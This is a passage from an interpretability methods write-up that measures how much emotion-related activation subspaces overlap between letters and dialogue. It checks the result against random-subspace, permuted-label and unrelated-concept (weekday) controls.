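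**Covariance-matched subspaces.** We draw four random vectors with the same variances and correlations as the activations for letters, do the same for dialogue, and compare the two spans. The average of 0.11 is close to the permuted-label value, as expected, because with random labels the class averages differ only through sampling error, which follows the covariance of the activations. For trained probes the two controls can give different values, and permuting the labels is then better because it repeats the fitting. The covariance control is useful when there are no labels to permute, as with the spans of autoencoder features.

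As a control, we estimate a subspace in the same way for an unrelated concept, the weekday on which these same texts are set. The weekday ranges from Monday to Friday and varies independently of the emotion. Emotion in letters has an overlap of 0.22 with weekday in dialogue, and the reverse comparison gives 0.20. Most of the original 0.30 therefore isn't specific to emotion.

The excess over the unrelated concept is 0.09, and identical emotion subspaces would exceed it by 0.39, so by this measure the two contexts share about 23% of what they could. This figure depends on a single comparison concept, which may not be fully unrelated to emotion because the model might associate Mondays with sadness. Repeating the test with several unrelated concepts would show how much the 0.21 baseline varies and whether the 0.09 excess is larger than that variation.
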